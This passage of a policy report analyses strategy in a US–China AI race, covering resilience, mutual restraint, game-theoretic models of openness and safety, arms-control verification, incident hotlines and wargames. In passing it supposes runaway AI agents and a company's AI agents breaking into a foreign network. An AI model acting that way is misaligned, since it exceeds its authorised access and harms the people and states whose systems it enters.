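Sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent because it depends on secrecy, and a rival has to know about a threat to be deterred by it. If Beijing proved that it could get into an American laboratory's network, the laboratory would close the gap, but without that proof Washington might not believe the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that secret cyberattacks could lead a government into a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems, so that both sides expected to win.

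### Resilience

A state can also prepare to survive a rival's lead in AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. Their proposal is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster and leave leaders as many options as possible however the race develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

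General defence is the response that depends least on reading the rival correctly. A hospital with its own generator and tested backups is better protected against Chinese hackers, criminals and runaway AI agents. Suppose a general defence would prevent half the damage from any serious cyberattack, while a defence designed against Chinese methods would prevent 80% of the damage from a Chinese attack and none from any other. If both cost the same, the specialised defence is better only if there is more than a 62.5% chance that the attack would come from China. An official needs to judge only whether the chance is above 62.5%, not its exact value or why China might attack.

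The other half of Rideout, countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, does require knowledge of the adversary. A navy that does not know whether the main danger will be drone swarms or better submarine detection cannot buy a full defence against both, but it can choose equipment that helps against either, such as decoys and backup communications.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive AI strategy. Opponents may say that spending on resilience diverts money from the race, but an early lead may not last if a country's companies have to shut down for months after an attack or an accident.

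Some kinds of resilience can alarm a rival. Mazarr suggests concealing, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, and defending it against physical and virtual attack. If the United States moved its largest AI computers into hidden underground sites, analysts in Beijing would find American capability harder to estimate, and might conclude that Washington was preparing to race in secret. Repairs to the power grid don't pose this problem, so a government that wants to be resilient without causing alarm could begin with power stations, hospitals and ports.

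Resilience also conflicts with MAIM. Delaney says supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. They should also want AI companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and interfere if necessary. Under Rideout, a government would try to remove those weaknesses.

### Restraint

Mazarr proposes a combination of resilience and restraint that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also collect more intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make its society more resilient. Mazarr doesn't expect promises alone to settle much, because the two governments trust each other too little.

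His proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and little in others, so that no single moment would give one country power over the rest. He also expects leaders on all sides to see this and be less tempted to attack. That expectation is doubtful, since governments have often misjudged new technology. If leaders came to expect a sudden breakthrough, the promises would probably fail first, but the investment in resilience would still be useful.

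A promise alone is not enough, because the power and aims of the state making it can both change. Patell and Guest therefore list measures that would make it harder for the United States to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They think several of these measures together might reassure a rival, though no single one would.

AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave. The model would then refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. Chinese analysts could read a published specification, but they could not easily confirm that the American armed forces used the same model. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also remove such safeguards cheaply.

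Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the wording of the requirement could leave out AI-enabled attacks. A 2014 bill, which never became law, covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Congress could also limit the secrecy of weapons programmes that use AI, but Patell and Guest warn that new rules for such weapons could lead a rival to think the weapons were about to appear.

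More speculative proposals would bind the United States more tightly. It could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A very powerful United States might try to take them back, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at once. The United States could also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Engineers would first have to design sensors that reliably recognised an attack, and the rival would need some way to check those sensors.

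A government can adopt low-risk cooperative measures while it is still unsure whether its rival is peaceful, and hold back the riskier ones until the rival has responded in kind. Consulting Congress would do the United States little harm even if China turned out to be hostile, while giving up physical control of its chips could do it a great deal.

### Would openness make the race safer?

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that when governments are unsure of a rival's progress, exchanging information can make a race either safer or more dangerous. The model covers accidents with a new military technology, not war.

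Two states each have a fixed research capability *x* and choose a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows research, so a state's performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and the winner then uses the technology. With probability *s* this goes well. Otherwise, a disaster harms both states equally.

A state values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − *η*, where *η* measures enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, the rival's safe win is worth only 0.1 to the state, so it would rather win with a 20% chance of avoiding disaster than let the rival win with no risk of disaster.

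In the simplest version the race is fully decisive, meaning that the state with the better performance always wins. If both states know both capabilities, the leader can choose some safety, but not so much that its rival would gain by taking more risk to overtake it. The leader's safety level is then the gap in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. If each state knows only its own capability, it has to guess whether it is ahead. A strong state expects to be ahead, so it chooses more safety than a weak state does. When capabilities are uniformly distributed, each state's safety level is *x* / (1 + *η*), up to a maximum of 1.

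The table applies these formulas to capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 0.9.

| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 0% | 89% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 47% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 30% | 38% |

The two strong states abandon safety to win when they discover that they are almost level, while the leader of the weaker pair can slow down and work safely when the two discover that they are far apart. The percentages depend on the units chosen, so they are not forecasts, but neither effect depends on these particular numbers.

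Openness is safer on average when luck plays a larger part. In the full model, the chance that state 1 wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−*mL*)), where *L* is its lead in performance and *m* measures how decisive the race is. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer when *m* is below 6. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives state 1 a 65% chance of winning. States that know they are level have the most to gain from cutting corners in a decisive race, so they also return to safety fastest when cutting corners helps less.

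Danger can also come from the state that loses. If both sides test the technology during the race, each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. AI resembles this case, since an American or Chinese model could cause an accident long before anyone had won. In the version of the model where no state knows any capability, even its own, making both equally responsible for safety can reduce each state's safety level by 45% at an enmity of 0.9. However, the laggard may not always take such risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

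Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with several historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans learned that they were behind but close, and they hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. By 1990 South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. During the missile gap, the Americans wrongly believed they were behind and built far more missiles than the Soviet Union had. Openness might have prevented that buildup. These cases show that information changed how fast governments worked, but they are weaker evidence that it changed how safely they worked.

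Early nuclear research is a better example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries kept publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans were working fast and in secret.

It is unclear how decisive a lead in AI would be. Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, which suggests that a small lead has not been decisive so far. Automated research could change that by turning a small lead into a large one. Neither government can know in advance whether exchanging information about their capabilities would calm the race or speed it up, because each knows only its own. They could ask a neutral body to compare the two programmes and publish the results only if they were far apart, but then withholding the results would reveal that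 they were close.

The model leaves out two other dangers. A government that learns it is far behind may stop racing, as the model predicts, but it may also attack before the gap widens. And a state that reveals its capability may help its rival to copy it.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) examines the risk that monitoring will give away secrets. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is keeping it, but not so much that the monitoring endangers the inspected state. If the inspecting state needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer one to an arms race.

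In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors had to investigate the organisations that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons, but some of those organisations also protected him from being overthrown. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on them, and American and British aircraft bombed some of them in December 1998. Saddam's resistance to inspectors therefore did not prove that he was hiding weapons.

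How hard an AI agreement is to verify depends on what the two sides agree to check. Inspectors could measure how much electricity a data centre uses without learning how its models work, but to rule out a model trained for cyberattacks they might have to read its code. Governments could therefore agree more easily to limits on computing power than to limits on what models can do, though they would learn less about each other's capabilities.

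Warning a rival about an accident reveals less than allowing an inspection. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. In early October it was still too soon to judge either by its results. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, officials in Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing before it decided that it was under attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, promising to notify each other at once of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon.

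The message would be useful only if the other side answered and had some reason to believe it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so its notices would be easier to believe if it had reported accidents the other side had not yet noticed.

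### What formal models and strategy games can add

Researchers also use simple models to ask whether either country could stop racing on its own. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the choice to accelerate as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. Suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, so better intelligence about its rival would not change its choice.

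If racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2, and the other payoffs stay the same, a country does best by doing what its rival does. Intelligence about the rival's plans then becomes valuable. With these figures, the country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below one half. Evidence that haste is dangerous could therefore make cooperation possible, but only between governments that can form some idea of each other's plans. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of decisions by the United States and China, in which each can respond to what the other has done.

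These models calculate what players would do if they had the stated aims. In a strategy game, real people make the choices, and they may misunderstand the situation, disagree with their colleagues or think of something the designers had not. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants responded to an invented robot insurgency. The players decided that a successful response depended on work done before the crisis. They wanted a detailed plan, more resilient infrastructure and the means to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly. The scenario was not about rivalry between states, and an exercise that begins in the middle of a disaster is likely to make players wish they had prepared, but their account of what was missing is still useful.

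Wargames cannot show how likely a war is. If six out of ten games ended in an attack, the true rate for games of that kind could be from about 26% to 88% (95% confidence interval). The rate among real governments might be different again, because players do not risk their own cities and have hours to make decisions that leaders might discuss for weeks. If Americans play the Chinese leaders, their choices also reflect American ideas of China more than China itself.

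A game about an opaque rival can also remove the uncertainty it is meant to study. If the organisers announce that China will have superintelligence in three months, the players no longer have to work out whether this is true. The organisers could instead give every group the same ambiguous briefings, then new evidence that depends on whether the rival's programme is dangerous or harmless. If players attacked equally often in both versions, this would show that the new evidence had made little difference to their decisions.
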